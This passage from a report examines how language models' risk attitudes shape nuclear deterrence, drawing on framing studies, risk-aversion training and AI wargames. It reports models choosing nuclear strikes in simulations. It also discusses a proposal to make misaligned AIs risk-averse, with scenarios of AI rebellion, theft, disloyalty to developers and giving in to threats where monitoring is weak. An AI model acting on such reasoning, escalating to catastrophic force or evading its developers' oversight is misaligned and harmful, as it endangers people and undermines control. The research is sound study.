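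Small changes in wording can also have a large effect on how much risk a model takes. Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased each problem twice, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. When the models had no cards to read, the size of the framing effect varied between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A researcher who used only one version could therefore conclude that a model was almost unaffected by framing or extremely sensitive to it.

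Wording also affects models' answers to questions that have a correct answer. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics, with each question rephrased many times. Some versions hinted at the right answer and others at a wrong one. Models with good average accuracy could score close to zero when they had to answer every version of a question correctly. That standard is very strict, because each case in yes-or-no form had at least 54 versions. A model that got each version right 95% of the time, independently, would get all 54 right only 6% of the time. Still, if an official's question already assumes an answer, the model may simply give that answer.

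### Asking in another language

The language a prompt is written in can change a decision even more than a paraphrase does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and Beta could not retaliate. Each model read a fixed history of nine rounds and then chose a level of pressure for the last round, from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (a nuclear strike). The prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and it didn't mention civilians or ethics.

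The history left Alpha far behind Beta, level with it or far ahead. Each model answered each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The table gives the share of runs with a nuclear strike, first in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha far behind | Level | Alpha far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% → 90% | 93% → 17% | 40% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% → 43% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
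| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% → 0% | 33% → 0% | 7% → 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 53% → 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93% → 97% | 88% → 97% | 79% → 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |

GPT-5.2 and three models not in the table, from Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek, launched in at least 83% of runs in every language, and Gemini Flash 3 launched in at least 68%. Japanese made a difference only for models that sometimes held back in English. Other languages could also make models more aggressive. When Alpha was far ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English but in every run in French and Portuguese. When the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but launched in 30% of runs in Portuguese.

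Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language of the reasoning, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Alpha far ahead. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and reasoning in English, it launched in 80% of runs, so the language of reasoning mattered more. The instruction to reason in English has no strategic content, yet adding it to the English prompt more than doubled the launch rate, from 40% to 93%.

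Claude Sonnet's explanations mentioned moral costs and lost lives more often in Japanese than in English. In English, the model launched in one of the 13 runs where its explanation mentioned them and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, shaped by the memory of the bombings, influences how the models reason in that language. This is plausible but hard to test from outside. A Claude model translated the prompts, so small differences in the translations could also have contributed, but the effect on Gemini Pro 3.1 and the results for reasoning language make this unlikely to be the whole explanation.

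Nobody threatened Alpha in this game, so the launch rates don't measure deterrence directly. But a model that gives weight to moral objections to an attack values a successful challenge less and is easier to deter. If those objections reduce the value of success in the running example from 10 to 5, the threshold for an expected-value maximiser drops from 9.1% to 4.8%. If they reduce the value of success below zero, the model holds back without any threat. Changing the language could therefore move a threshold without changing the model's attitude to risk.

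### Biased targets and erratic targets

A biased target can still be predictable. If a threatener knows that a model always treats a disputed province as lost land, and so has a threshold of 12.1%, the threatener can make it give way by creating a 13% risk. An erratic target has no single threshold. It might give way to a 5% risk on one occasion and ignore a 15% risk on another, so the threatener can only estimate the chance that a given risk will be enough.

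Schelling's calculation of when a threat is worth making shows how much this matters. As before, the threatener values success at 1, an unpunished challenge at 0 and the shared disaster at −10, and one threat in five fails for reasons unrelated to its size. If D is the overall chance that the threat works and r is the risk of disaster when it doesn't, the threat is worth

D − (1 − D) × 10r.

The table compares predictable targets with erratic ones whose thresholds are equally likely to fall anywhere in a range.

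| Threshold of the target | Best risk to threaten | Value to the threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | just over 10% | 0.6 |
| Anywhere from 5% to 15% | 15% | 0.5 |
| Always 20% | just over 20% | 0.4 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 40% | no threat | 0 |

If the target's risk tolerance varies only a little, the threatener can compensate by threatening a slightly larger risk. With wide variation, no threat is worth making. A small risk often fails to deter, and the threatener then has to run it. A risk large enough to deter the target at almost any level of tolerance is too dangerous to run when the threat fails for other reasons.

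Both sides do worst when the threatener mistakes an erratic target for a predictable one. Suppose the threatener tests a model many times, finds an average threshold of 20% and threatens a risk of 21%. If the threshold is always 20%, the threat is worth about 0.4. If it varies from 0 to 40%, the same threat works only 42% of the time and is worth about −0.8, which is worse than making no threat. Researchers who measure thresholds should therefore also report how much they vary between runs, wordings and languages.

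The government that uses the model can reduce some of this variation by asking the same question several times and following the majority. If a model recommends a strike in 40% of runs, a majority of 15 independent runs will recommend one only 21% of the time. Repetition doesn't correct for wording, though, because fifteen answers to a briefing that describes land as lost will all reflect that description. To find out whether the description matters, the official has to reword the briefing and ask again.

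The threatener usually can't do this, because it doesn't see the briefing. It may not know whether the province was described as lost land, which language the model reasoned in, or whether the odds were given as a chance of success or of disaster. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can therefore be predictable to its own government and still look erratic to the state trying to deter that government.

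## How training and prompts set a model's risk attitude

Like the briefing, the model's attitude to risk is hidden from the threatener. This attitude comes largely from the developer's training, but whoever operates the model can change it. The operator can write a new system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation), train the model on new examples, or alter its internal calculations while it runs. A government therefore has some choice over how easy its model is to deter, and it can also change this by accident.

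### Caution as a side effect of safety training

Developers fine-tune their models (train them further on selected examples) to make them helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found in *AI as Decision-Maker* that this also makes models more cautious. They gave 50 models five tests of risk attitude and repeated each test 100 times. In one test, the model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a 67% chance of losing it. Each dollar bet gains 15.5 cents on average, so a model that maximised expected value would bet all $10. Some models always did, while others bet little or nothing. Models with higher scores for safety and ethics tended to take less risk.

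That correlation doesn't show that ethical training causes caution, because companies that put more effort into ethics may also use different data or build larger models. Ouyang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, and used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in the fine-tuned models with the change in a comparison group. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The extra caution persisted even when the researchers prompted the models to like risk.

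This is good evidence that the fine-tuning caused the caution, but weaker evidence that ethics did. Examples that teach harmlessness probably contain many warnings and refusals, which could teach a model to avoid bets. Even training that has nothing to do with risk can make a model more cautious. In a control run for *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, researchers trained Gemma-4-12B, an open model from Google, to behave like the honest and welcoming keeper of a small-town mineral museum. Its share of cautious choices between gambles rose from 10% to 22%.

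A 10% rise in ethics would hardly affect deterrence. Under CARA, a model that bets $6 of its $10 has a risk-aversion coefficient just below 0.01 per dollar. If one unit in the running example is a dollar, the model's threshold is 5.3%. Betting 8% less would lower the threshold only to 5.0%. But some of the most thoroughly aligned models refused to bet at all, and even a model that bets $1 would have a threshold of about 0.1%.

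Newer models have had more safety training than GPT-4o, yet many of them follow expected value in small gambles. Other parts of their training must be able to offset the caution that safety training adds, at least where a calculation gives a clear answer. The caution may appear instead in questions that call for judgement. When Ouyang and colleagues asked models to predict how much companies would invest, based on transcripts of calls with investors, the most heavily fine-tuned models' predictions were too low. Such a model might also underestimate how boldly a foreign government will act.

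### A proposal to make models cautious on purpose

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power. They worry about misaligned AIs, which pursue goals that their developers didn't intend and might try to seize power. Their solution works like deterrence, because an AI that a company pays to cooperate has something to lose by rebelling.

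Suppose an AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it is risk-neutral, the company has to offer it more than half the universe. Now suppose it has CARA utility with a = 0.01 per dollar, written as 1 − exp(−0.01w) so that no wealth is worth 0 and unlimited wealth is worth 1. Rebellion is then worth 0.5. If the AI sees a 51% chance that the company will keep a promise to pay x dollars, cooperation is worth

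0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)),

which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Spread over time, that is about 10 cents a day.

More caution can also lead an AI to steal. Suppose the same AI could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At a = 0.01, stealing is worth 0.09, so the AI cooperates. At a = 0.1, stealing is worth 0.63 and cooperation at most 0.51, so it steals. A very cautious agent takes the surest gain, which may not be the one its developer wants.

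Thornley and MacAskill think such training could work, for two main reasons. First, a formula gives the right answer to every gamble, so trainers can reward the AI accurately, whereas it is often hard to tell whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction. Second, the AI's coefficient doesn't have to match the target exactly. If it were 10,000 times smaller than the target, keeping the AI loyal would cost about $3.94 million, which a company could still afford if the AI's work were valuable enough.

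One objection is that an AI this cheap to buy would be easy for an adversary to manipulate. Forethought answers that the AI would care much more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developer and a 50% chance of being paid by an outsider, it stays loyal however much the outsider offers. But an outsider that the AI trusts more than its developer could also win it over for a few hundred dollars.

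An adversary could also threaten the AI, for example by threatening to destroy the data centre that holds everything it has. Suppose refusing the adversary raises the AI's chance of losing everything by 5 percentage points, while helping the adversary raises it by 20 points, because the developer may find out and take everything away. The AI refuses. If the developer's monitoring is so weak that helping adds only 2 points, the AI gives in. A developer that wants a risk-averse AI to resist foreign threats therefore has to be good at catching disloyalty.

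Another objection is that a risk-averse AI might disobey instructions that increase the risk of catastrophe, particularly if it cares about human welfare for its own sake. Forethought estimates that such an AI would accept a doubling of the risk if it expected at least a 50% chance of receiving and spending its pay even in a catastrophe, and a tenfold increase if it expected at least a 90% chance. Pressing on in a crisis might raise the risk of nuclear war fiftyfold, from 0.1% to 5%. By the same reasoning, the AI would then need a 98% chance of receiving and spending its pay after a nuclear war. It would probably refuse, which would make the state that relies on it easy to deter.

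Thornley and MacAskill advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare. They also want the caution to apply only to the AI's own resources. A hedge fund can pay a cautious trader in a way that makes it worth taking risks with the fund's money, and a company could do the same with an AI. A government could therefore use an AI that takes risks with the country's security even though it is very careful with its own pay.

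### From small gambles to very large ones

Trainers can offer an AI only small gambles, so the proposal depends on the caution learned from them carrying over to enormous stakes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested this by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then giving it gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. The options in each test included a modest payment and a less likely but vast one.

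| Method | Chose the safe option at the highest stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Training on worked answers | 70% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

Activation steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs, without retraining it. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, but concluded that the caution is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable safeguard. Even after the most effective training, Qwen3-8B failed to choose the safe option about three times in ten.

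The jump in scale is also less demanding than it sounds. With a = 0.01 per dollar, an extra thousand dollars and an extra trillion are worth practically the same, so the right answer at high stakes is usually the option less likely to go wrong. A model that had learned only to choose that option would score well without having learned how cautious to be.

The amount at stake matters a great deal for deterrence. If one unit in the running example is $1, an agent with this coefficient has a threshold of 5.2%. If one unit is $10, so that the challenge could win $100 or lose $1,000, the threshold is about 0.003%. An agent that consistently acted on a = 0.01 per dollar would not knowingly take any noticeable risk of losing a large sum of its own money.

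### Training by written description

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* describes a way to teach a model how cautious to be without showing it any gambles in the test format. Thornley co-authored this study and the one by Zhang and colleagues, so people close to the proposal ran its main tests, though both studies report clear failures.

The researchers aimed for a = 0.01 per dollar. In their example, a coin flip pays $100 or nothing. Winning has a utility of −exp(−1), or −0.368, and getting nothing has a utility of −1, so the average is −0.684. The sure amount with the same utility is −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. The agent should therefore prefer the flip to a sure $37, but prefer a sure $39 to the flip. It should also gamble when the odds are good, such as by choosing a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5.

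A short first-person character description set out this attitude. One version includes the phrase "risk-averse, not timid". The teacher was a copy of the model with the description in its prompt. The student was the same model without the description, and training pushed its answers towards those the teacher would have given. The 960 training prompts were everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one.

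The researchers tried 12 versions of the description on each of four models. The table shows how often a model chose the option that fits a = 0.01 in ordinary gambles with medium to astronomical stakes. The figures after training are for the best of the 12 versions.

| Model | Before training | After training | Description in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
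| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |

The training seems to have worked well on the Gemma models and poorly on the Qwen models, but the ranking was almost reversed in other formats. The next table shows how the same trained models did when the choice was part of a longer task, when they had to act through a software tool, when words replaced numerical odds, when they had to divide a budget, and when the gamble was good enough that a suitably cautious agent should take it.

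| Model | Longer work | Software tool | Odds in words | Budget | Good gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67% | 90% | 95% | 56% | 59% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86% | 97% | 100% | 75% | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 100% | 97% | 86% | 98% |

The instructions may explain why the Qwen models did so much better here. In the ordinary gambles, a system prompt told every model to think briefly and not explain its calculations. The other formats had no such prompt, and the trained Qwen models wrote long answers to the budget questions. The character description told them to write out the calculation before choosing, so the system prompt probably hid much of what they had learned. A threatener who tested such a model with quick questions would find it bolder than it is when it has time to work through a problem.

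In these formats, Gemma-4-31B seems to have refused gambles regardless of the odds. It put little or nothing at risk in the budget questions, usually answering in a couple of tokens (words or parts of words), and turned down every good gamble, having accepted all of them before training. In the ordinary format it still took 62% of the gambles worth taking, down from 82%. A test of a model's caution therefore has to include risks worth taking, because in the three formats where the cautious option was always right, the model's refusals looked like perfect calibration.

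The trained caution also extended little to gambles with lives or a user's money. With the best description, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that fit a = 0.01 rose from 23% to 81% when the gambles were over computing time. The share stayed at 15% when lives were at stake and rose only from 21% to 26% when the money belonged to a user. This is roughly what the researchers wanted, because the description restricted the caution to the model's own resources. But a model acting for a state can therefore pass a test of risk aversion and still be willing to risk citizens' lives.

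As a side effect, training also made all four models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. For Qwen3.8-27B, the share of such answers rose from 33% to an average of 72% across the 12 descriptions. A target that cares less about the future is harder to deter with punishments that take years to hurt, such as economic sanctions.

The same method can make a model more willing to take risks. Another control run used a rewritten description, in which the model valued each extra dollar more than the last. After training on it, Gemma-4-31B agreed with 96% of a set of risk-seeking statements, up from 51%, and its cautious choices in the ordinary gambles fell from 14% to 3%.

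### Prompts, personas and emotions

An operator may not need to train the model. Putting the description in the prompt made all four models choose cautiously at least 85% of the time, and on the ordinary gambles it worked much better than training did for the Qwen models. The description also included an instruction to treat the coefficient as a setting and adopt any other value the operator chose. If a model reliably followed this instruction, an official could change its deterrence threshold by entering a different number. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes training one model so that the operator can adjust its aversion to rare harmful outputs during use, though this concerns the text the model writes, not its choices between gambles.

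Personas can change a model's risk attitude, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo's probability weighting, and so can emotions. Tak and colleagues induced emotions in Qwen3-4B either by prompting it to imagine feeling afraid or angry, or by activation steering with the model's internal patterns for those emotions.

Without a prompt to feel fear, the model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble as soon as the gamble was worth more on average. With the prompt, it almost never gambled, however good the odds were, even when the wording was mild. It also rejected every gamble that could end in a loss, so the researchers could conclude only that its loss aversion, λ, exceeded the most favourable ratio of gain to loss on offer. A prompt to feel anger instead made the model accept some gambles that were worse on average than the sure amount.

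Activation steering towards fear had a smaller effect that grew with the strength of the steering, and the model still gambled more when the odds were better. In mixed gambles, it accepted a possible loss only if the gamble offered a fixed extra gain. Such a fixed requirement matters less as the stakes grow, whereas a higher λ matters just as much. If the target in the running example required an extra 2 units before taking a challenge, its threshold would fall from 9.1% to 7.3%. If both the prize and the catastrophe were ten times larger, the same 2 units would lower it only to 8.9%.

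The model's reasoning suggests that it treated the prompt as an instruction. It typically reasoned calmly about what a frightened person would do and then did that. Reasoning made the model more consistent when no emotion was involved, but also more responsive to the emotional prompts. These experiments show that an operator can make a model act frightened or angry with a few words, but not that a threat would frighten it.

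Prompts don't always override training, since Ouyang and colleagues' fine-tuned models remained cautious when told to like risk. The studies used different models and tests, so they don't show whether prompts or training has the stronger effect in general. A government that wanted to make sure a model was bolder could use both fine-tuning and prompts. Forethought cites an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-4o on only 32 examples made it choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse.

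### What a deterrer can find out

A state that wants to deter a government advised by a language model can test the public version of that model. But the state usually can't see the system prompt, any further training, or the setting of a steering pattern. Asking the model about its risk attitude may not help either, because a military operator could tell it not to disclose its traits, as the template for the character descriptions told the teacher.

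An AI that is cautious about large sums may also look risk-neutral in small gambles. Forethought describes an AI that it says would cost $3.94 million to keep loyal. That AI would look risk-neutral even in a gamble over $2,000.

A measurement of a model's risk attitude can also go out of date when the model is updated. Ouyang and colleagues found that a given model's attitude was stable across tests but that models from the same family could differ widely, and they warn that an unannounced update could disrupt decisions tuned to the old version. Results from the token game of Mikaelson and colleagues suggest how large the change could be. If one token is one unit and CARA holds, GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent of 7.57 implies a threshold of about 0.3%, and GPT-5.1's of 9.29 implies about 4%. Under these assumptions, a 1% risk of catastrophe would deter GPT-4.1 but not GPT-5.1.

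A military version of a model could be bolder or more cautious than the public one. If harmlessness training makes models cautious, a defence ministry that removes some of that training to stop the model refusing military tasks might also make the model bolder. The ministry might also choose a bolder model deliberately, because it would be harder to threaten, or make the model more cautious to prevent accidents.

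A threatener who assumes that the military version of a model is as cautious as the public one can make a threat that fails. Suppose the public model has a threshold of 5.2%. Schelling's threatener from earlier values success at 1 and the shared disaster at −10, and faces a 20% chance that any threat fails. Threatening a 6% risk is worth 0.68 if the military version is equally cautious, but if that version maximises expected value, the threat never works and is worth −0.6. Threatening a 10% risk is worth 0.6 in both cases. A threatener who can't tell which version it faces therefore does better to plan for the less cautious one, even though a smaller risk would have been enough against the cautious one.

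## How models respond to threats and penalties in experiments

Most of the thresholds so far come from choices between lotteries. Researchers can also threaten a model in a simulated crisis, or penalise it in a game, and see whether it backs down. These experiments are closer to real deterrence, but their results are harder to interpret, because a model that ignores a threat may be willing to run the risk, may not believe the threat, or may see no benefit in complying.

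The first well-known experiments of this kind date from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably in wargames between invented countries. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies tested models that are now old.

### Nuclear crisis games

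In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a signal and an action. The signal was a public statement of what the model intended to do, and the action could differ from it.

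The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action also had a number that the models couldn't see:

- −95 for complete surrender
- 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions
- 100 for all-out conventional war
- 125 for announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration
- 450 for a tactical nuclear strike on a military target
- 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities

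The side with the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Any action at 125 or above had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that raised the action by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the increase was accidental.

At least one side reached 450 or more in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even the symbolic ones. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of choices.

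### How often the threats worked

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The table shows how often the opponent lowered its action on the next turn.

| After | Cases | Opponent de-escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level action (125 or above) | 268 | 25% |
| An action at 450 or above | 28 | 14% or 18% |
| An explicit threat ("if you do X, I will do Y") | 285 | 27% |

Payne gives 18% in the text for actions at 450 or above, but the detailed count is 4 out of 28, or 14%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 33%. Payne's blog post about the study, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), applies the 25% figure to tactical nuclear weapons, but in the paper it covers all nuclear-level actions, about nine in ten of which were below 450.

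The 25% figure means little on its own, because opponents may have de-escalated just as often when nobody had taken a nuclear-level action. Payne doesn't report that rate, and the 27% rate after explicit threats can't replace it, since a side could make such a threat and take a nuclear-level action on the same turn. Payne has published the full results, so other researchers could calculate the missing rate.

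The measure also suits compellence better than deterrence. A deterrent threat succeeds if the target does not escalate, but Payne counts a threat as effective only if the opponent de-escalates. If an opponent was about to launch a tactical strike but repeated its previous move out of fear, the threat would count as a failure. Payne infers that the models treated nuclear weapons as tools of compellence, but this measure could not have detected most successful deterrence.

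The rules also gave a threatened side little reason to comply, because its opponent had no way to make the believable promise Schelling called for, that a side that complies will be spared. A side that de-escalated lost territory to an opponent that didn't, and no rule could bind the opponent to stop. Several scenario descriptions also stated that the country would lose its allies or invite further challenges if it backed down. Conceding would therefore not have helped a model win.

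The games also lacked a disaster much worse than losing. They ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn, and this never happened. A country could lose by suffering a nuclear attack or by steadily giving up territory.

Some threats probably failed because the target didn't believe them. In one game, Gemini judged that GPT-5.2 was bluffing about nuclear war, shortly before GPT-5.2 attacked. GPT-5.2 itself underestimated its opponents' actions by 43 points on average. In the running example, a target that maximises expected value would hold back if it knew the real risk was 15%, but it goes ahead if it thinks the risk is 5%. The models made a forecast on every turn, so Payne's data could show whether they behaved differently when they expected a nuclear attack.

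Payne also argues, from the three games that models played against themselves, that high credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. In Claude's game, each side found the other highly credible, and the conflict turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. GPT-5.2's game also had high credibility on both sides, but it ran for the full 40 turns and neither side went above 125. Gemini's game had low credibility and turned nuclear on turn 1. Three games with such different results can't establish any effect of credibility.

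### Deadlines and certain defeat

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action per game rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with deadlines. It reached 450 or above in all eight of its deadline games, but in only one of its six appearances in open-ended games, counting both sides of the game against itself. The other two models changed little.

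| Model | Average action, open-ended → deadline | Wins against other models, open-ended → deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 → 200 | 0 of 4 → 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 → 198 | 6 of 6 → 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 → 180 | 1 of 4 → 3 of 8 |

One explanation comes from prospect theory, which holds that people tend to gamble when they face a sure loss. A model that is behind when time runs out faces such a loss. GPT-5.2's reasoning on the last turn of one game fits this explanation. The model wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", and it launched a tactical strike.

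But a player that maximises expected value would do the same. If a model's only goal is to win, the game has two outcomes, so the model will choose the move with the best chance of winning whatever its risk preferences. An ice hockey team that is a goal behind in the last minute replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker for the same reason.

Attitude to risk matters only if the model also cares about something else, such as avoiding nuclear destruction. Even then, a deadline can have a large effect that doesn't depend on prospect theory. In the running example, restraint is worth 0. The table shows how the threshold changes if restraint instead leads to a certain loss, while a successful challenge is still worth 10 and the catastrophe −100. The last column uses Tversky and Kahneman's loss aversion and diminishing sensitivity, with undistorted probabilities.

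| Value of restraint | Expected value | CARA, a = 0.02 | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| −50 | 55% | 29% | 57% |
| −100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A 10% risk of catastrophe deters all three targets when restraint is worth 0, but none of them when restraint is worth −50. If restraint is as bad as the catastrophe, no risk short of certainty deters any of them. A model that escalates when facing certain defeat is therefore not necessarily risk-seeking. To tell, researchers would need to know what probability the model assigned to success and how bad it rated each outcome.

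GPT-5.2 remained restrained in the open-ended games even though it kept losing. Its stated aims often included avoiding the use of nuclear weapons. Payne suggests a separate cause for this restraint: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. In this explanation, training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but certain defeat could overcome that reluctance. Payne acknowledges that this is impossible to prove from outside OpenAI.

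The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be what changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. In one scenario, the prompt warned that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear strike and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would end the country's independence, and the prompt told the model to consider all options. Payne acknowledges the problem but argues that the models behaved too consistently across scenarios for the content to explain the change.

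The best evidence for a deadline effect comes from a contest over rare minerals. Its prompt mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor national survival, but GPT-5.2's highest actions were between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. But that scenario also had a winner-takes-all rule, so the deadline wasn't the only difference. Payne adds that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario that had no enforced deadline, but gives no figures. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would settle the question.

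Payne's account of GPT-5.2's most extreme actions is inconsistent. GPT-5.2 reached 1,000 (all-out war) in two games. The main text says that it chose 950 (a final warning) in one and 725 (several tactical strikes) in the other, and that accidents raised both to 1,000, but four footnotes say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war. The main text is probably right about the second game, because GPT-5.2's explanation described strikes on military targets only, which matches 725. The discrepancy matters because a model that stops short of all-out war when facing certain defeat still gives some weight to the catastrophe.

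The prompts also gave one leader a "moderate" risk tolerance and the other a "high" one. If a model planned to match or exceed the action it expected from its opponent, it had to explain why it accepted the risk. Payne points out that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, which is good evidence that the differences between models didn't come from the roles. But personas can change a model's risk attitude, so the games don't show how much risk any of these models would take without an assigned persona.

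### Where the escalation comes from

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a very different result from a similar crisis. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-standing border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own goals and avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war without any demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear war followed.

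League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes more from the objectives in a game than from the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the training data, which they argued contains far more writing about coercion than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players also described their moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, and this could account for some of the difference in results.

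An objective can affect deterrence without changing a model's attitude to risk, by making winning more valuable. If an instruction to win raises the prize in the running example from 10 to 50, the threshold for an expected-value maximiser rises from 9.1% to 33%.

Models seem much less willing to use nuclear weapons when they answer a single question than when they play a long game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, asked eight models what a nuclear-armed state should do in 76 crises. The models could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked each question five times and shuffled the options.

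Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model, but only in 1.9% of its answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models made nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

Payne's 95% is a share of whole games, each with many chances to escalate, so it is not directly comparable with these results. Of the roughly 650 choices Payne's models made, between 28 and 70 (4% to 11%) were at 450 or above. The upper figure assumes that every final move was at that level. Some of these choices were threats to destroy cities, at 850 and 950, rather than nuclear strikes. The results differ mainly in milder nuclear moves. At least 41% of the choices in Payne's games were at 125 or above, while nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% to 23% of the answers in the benchmark.

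Jensen and colleagues also tested whether a warning that the state's survival was at stake made models more aggressive. When they added the warning and a sentence that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, the share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change. The warning and the suggestion of a strike always appeared together, so either could have caused the rise.

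For GPT-5.2, this is much smaller than the change between Payne's open-ended and deadline games. One plausible reason is that a player who is losing a long game as time runs out may face certain defeat if it holds back, and a warning in a single question doesn't create that situation. Touchent's game also had a final round, and the victim couldn't retaliate. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear strike in almost every run of that game.

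Which country the model advised affected its answers more than the warning did. Averaged across models, 31% of answers were nuclear when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. The models sometimes reasoned from a country's actual policies, such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Someone making a threat may therefore learn little about how a model would advise one government from tests in which it advises another.

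Jensen and colleagues also found some evidence on whether menus cause escalation. They repeated a sample of questions with "none of the above" added and asked models that chose it what they would do instead. At least one of two expert reviewers judged 28 of the 40 alternatives to be similar to the model's usual answer, and only one of the 40 involved nuclear weapons. This suggests the menu had a limited effect in single questions, which makes League and Dawson's explanation somewhat more likely, but a menu might matter more over many turns.

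Individual answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24% of them, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This happened on 42% of the questions for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so DeepSeek-V3.2's response to a threat would be harder to predict.

### Games of Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both crash. This resembles the running example, except that the chance of catastrophe depends on what the other driver does. Suppose that if only one driver swerves, that driver loses 10 and the other wins 10. Each loses 100 if they crash, and nothing changes if both swerve. An expected-value maximiser swerves if it estimates more than a 10% chance that the other driver will go straight.

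In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 379 stories with this structure, set in situations where AI could cause serious harm. They scored how often two copies of a model reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff, usually both swerving. The average was 77%, compared with 47% in Prisoner's Dilemma stories, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

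| Model | Chicken | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 54% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 27% |

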